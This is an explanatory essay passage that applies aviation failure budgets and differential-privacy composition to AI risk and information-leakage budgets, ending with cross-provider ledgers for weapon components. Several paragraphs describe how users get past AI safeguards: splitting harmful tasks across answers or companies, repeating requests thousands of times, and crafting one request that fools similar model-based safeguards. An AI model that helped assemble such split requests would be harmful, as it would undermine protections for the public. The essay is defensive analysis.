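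Hidden failures can build up between inspections. In one FAA example, a part fails unnoticed at a rate of four per million hours and is checked every 1,000 hours. By the time of the check, the chance that it has failed reaches 0.4%, which exceeds the limit of 0.1%. Checking every 250 hours would keep the chance within the limit.

The FAA doesn't accept the calculation by itself. A figure of one in a billion isn't sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can occur, or if the design allows a single failure to be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

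Aviation's limit also applies to each hour of flight, so more flying means more accidents. At a rate of one accident per 10 million hours, a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year would average five accidents a year from system failures. An AI fleet can grow much faster than an aircraft fleet. Even if each run had only a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, 100 million runs a day would produce a failure every ten days on average.

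### A privacy budget that every query draws down

*Differential privacy* is a method for answering questions about a database without revealing much about any one person in it. Suppose a hospital publishes the number of its patients who have a certain disease. Someone who knows the diagnosis of every patient except Anna could work out hers by subtraction. To prevent this, the hospital adds random noise to its answers.

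A randomised method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible answers,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S).

If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so Anna's record can make an answer at most about 11% more likely. For a count of patients, the hospital can achieve this by adding noise with a standard deviation of about 14.

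That much noise hides Anna in one answer. But if the hospital adds new noise each time, an analyst can ask the same question 10,000 times and average the answers. The noise in that average has a standard deviation of only 0.14, small enough to reveal whether the count includes her. The hospital therefore counts every answer against a budget.

Under *basic composition*, the amounts simply add up, so 100 queries at 0.1 each use 10. *Advanced composition*, a theorem that Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan published in 2010, usually gives a lower total for a long series. In return, it adds a small slack δ to the right-hand side of the definition, which means roughly that the bound may fail with probability δ. For k queries at ε each, the total is

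ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

With k = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, this comes to 4.80 + 1.05, or about 5.9. The total is lower because the noise makes some answers suggest that Anna is in the data and others suggest that she isn't, and these partly cancel out.

| Queries at 0.1 each | Basic total | Advanced total, with a slack of 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 25.7 |

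The basic rule gives the better bound for fewer than 29 queries. Neither bound offers Anna much protection after 100 queries. Under the basic rule, her record could make a series of answers up to 22,000 times as likely, and under the advanced rule about 350 times, apart from the slack. To keep the basic total at 1, a hospital could answer only ten of these queries, unless it added more noise to each.

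Both rules still hold if the analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. If he also chooses how much of the budget each question uses, he can adjust the amount in response to a lucky result. Basic composition still works, since the hospital can refuse any question that would take the sum over the limit. The advanced formula applies only to amounts fixed beforehand, so a hospital that lets the analyst choose them as he goes needs a modified stopping rule, called a *privacy filter*.

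Analysts can also pool their answers. If 20 analysts have a budget of 1 each, together they can use a budget of 20, and the hospital may never learn that they are working together. As with the shared stock of medicine, the safe solution is one budget for the whole database, shared by all analysts. Even a shared budget doesn't protect Anna fully if a second hospital also has her record, because neither hospital's budget includes the other's answers.

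### What AI developers can copy

The closest equivalent in AI is a budget for leaked information. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a user who has a private document on his device and wants help from a company's model over the internet. A program on the device measures how much the document changed each piece of the answer and counts that amount against the budget, in units called *nats* (about 1.44 bits each). With a budget of 4 nats, the company has at most a 34% chance of guessing a random six-digit code in the document.

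These budgets also add up. Four answers at 4 nats each can leak 16 nats, but the code contains only 13.8, so after the fourth answer the bound no longer rules out that the company knows the code.

A strict budget makes the system less useful. Yuan and colleagues tested the system on school mathematics problems, with the numbers hidden from the company's model. Without a limit, the system raised a small on-device model's accuracy from 41% to 83%, but each answer used 52 to 72 nats on average. With a limit of 16 nats or less, accuracy stayed close to what the company's model achieved without the numbers.

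They also show why the budget must cover everything that leaves the device. For comparison, they tested an existing method in which the device drafts text and the company's model accepts or rejects it. The final answers never contained the code, but in 5 of 48 sessions all six digits reached the company in rejected drafts.

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) applies a similar limit to harmful information that a user could piece together from many answers, and also finds a trade-off between safety and usefulness. According to *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), the minimum number of queries an attacker needs is inversely proportional to the information each answer leaks.

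Nats can measure what someone learns about a code, but not the harm done by a deleted database or a wrong diagnosis. Aviation regulators have no common unit for harm either. They sort failures into classes by severity and limit the probability of each class. An AI company could similarly set one limit on failures that kill someone and another on those that cost more than $1 million, without deciding how many dollars a life is worth.

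Harms that combine are harder to handle. In a standard scheme that splits a secret so that any k shares reveal it, even k − 1 shares reveal nothing. A ledger that assessed each share alone would therefore record zero risk for all k. The composition rules for differential privacy avoid this mistake by requiring each answer to be private given all the earlier ones, which the last share is not. An AI ledger could likewise record the risk each act adds, given everything already done. The first nine components of a weapon might then use almost none of the risk budget and the tenth all of it, but only if the ledger includes the first nine.

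Aviation's probabilities also describe parts that break by accident, whereas people look for an AI system's weaknesses on purpose. A user can repeat a request 10,000 times, as Angell and colleagues did, so the company has to limit a user's attempts as well as the failure rate per run.

Backup safeguards are also less reliable against such a user. If three safeguards each miss one harmful request in 10,000, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss only one in a trillion. But if they are similar language models, one cleverly worded request may get past all of them.

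### A count across providers

A user can get nine components from one company's model and the tenth from another's. AI companies generally don't pool their users' records, so the second company's ledger would not include the first nine.

To keep a shared count, companies would first need a way to recognise the same person in different services, which raises the problems with shared identities described earlier. They would also have to agree on a list of components, so that an entry meant the same thing at every company, and on how long each entry counts. Somebody would have to add up the entries, decide who may see them and hear complaints from people with wrong entries. FinCEN already collects reports from many banks, but only on large or suspicious transactions, and the first nine components may be neither large nor suspicious.

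The privacy cost depends on what the companies share:

| What companies share | What it could reveal | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Total incidents of each kind | Whether the combined failure rate is rising | Very low |
| A list of banned users | A banned user who moves to another company | A wrongly banned user loses access everywhere |
| Each user's components, in a central file | A task split between companies | One office holds sensitive records on many people |
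| Encrypted components, which the companies can count without reading | A task split between companies | Lower, but errors are hard to find |

Differential privacy would suit the first row, because companies could add noise to the totals they publish. It can't help find one person who splits a task, because it is designed to hide the effect of any one person's record.

Encryption could protect people who stay below the threshold, because existing methods let several companies compute a total together while revealing only whether it exceeds a limit. But users would have trouble discovering errors in their own entries, and whoever controls the list of components could quietly add a political topic.

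False alarms would also invade more people's privacy at this scale. If a shared system covered 200 million users and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them each year, officials would open the records of 200,000 innocent people, probably including many doctors, journalists and security researchers.

Companies could reduce both drawbacks by counting only components of the most serious harms, such as biological weapons. If one user in 10,000 ever received such a component, the system would hold records on 20,000 people instead of 200 million. This version seems the most defensible and would also be the easiest for competing companies to agree on.

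It would still miss anyone who runs a downloaded model on his own computer, because no company sees those conversations. For harms that require physical materials, the seller may be better able to keep count. A chemical supplier can add up a customer's orders without knowing which model he used or what he asked it, although the customer could still split his orders among several suppliers.
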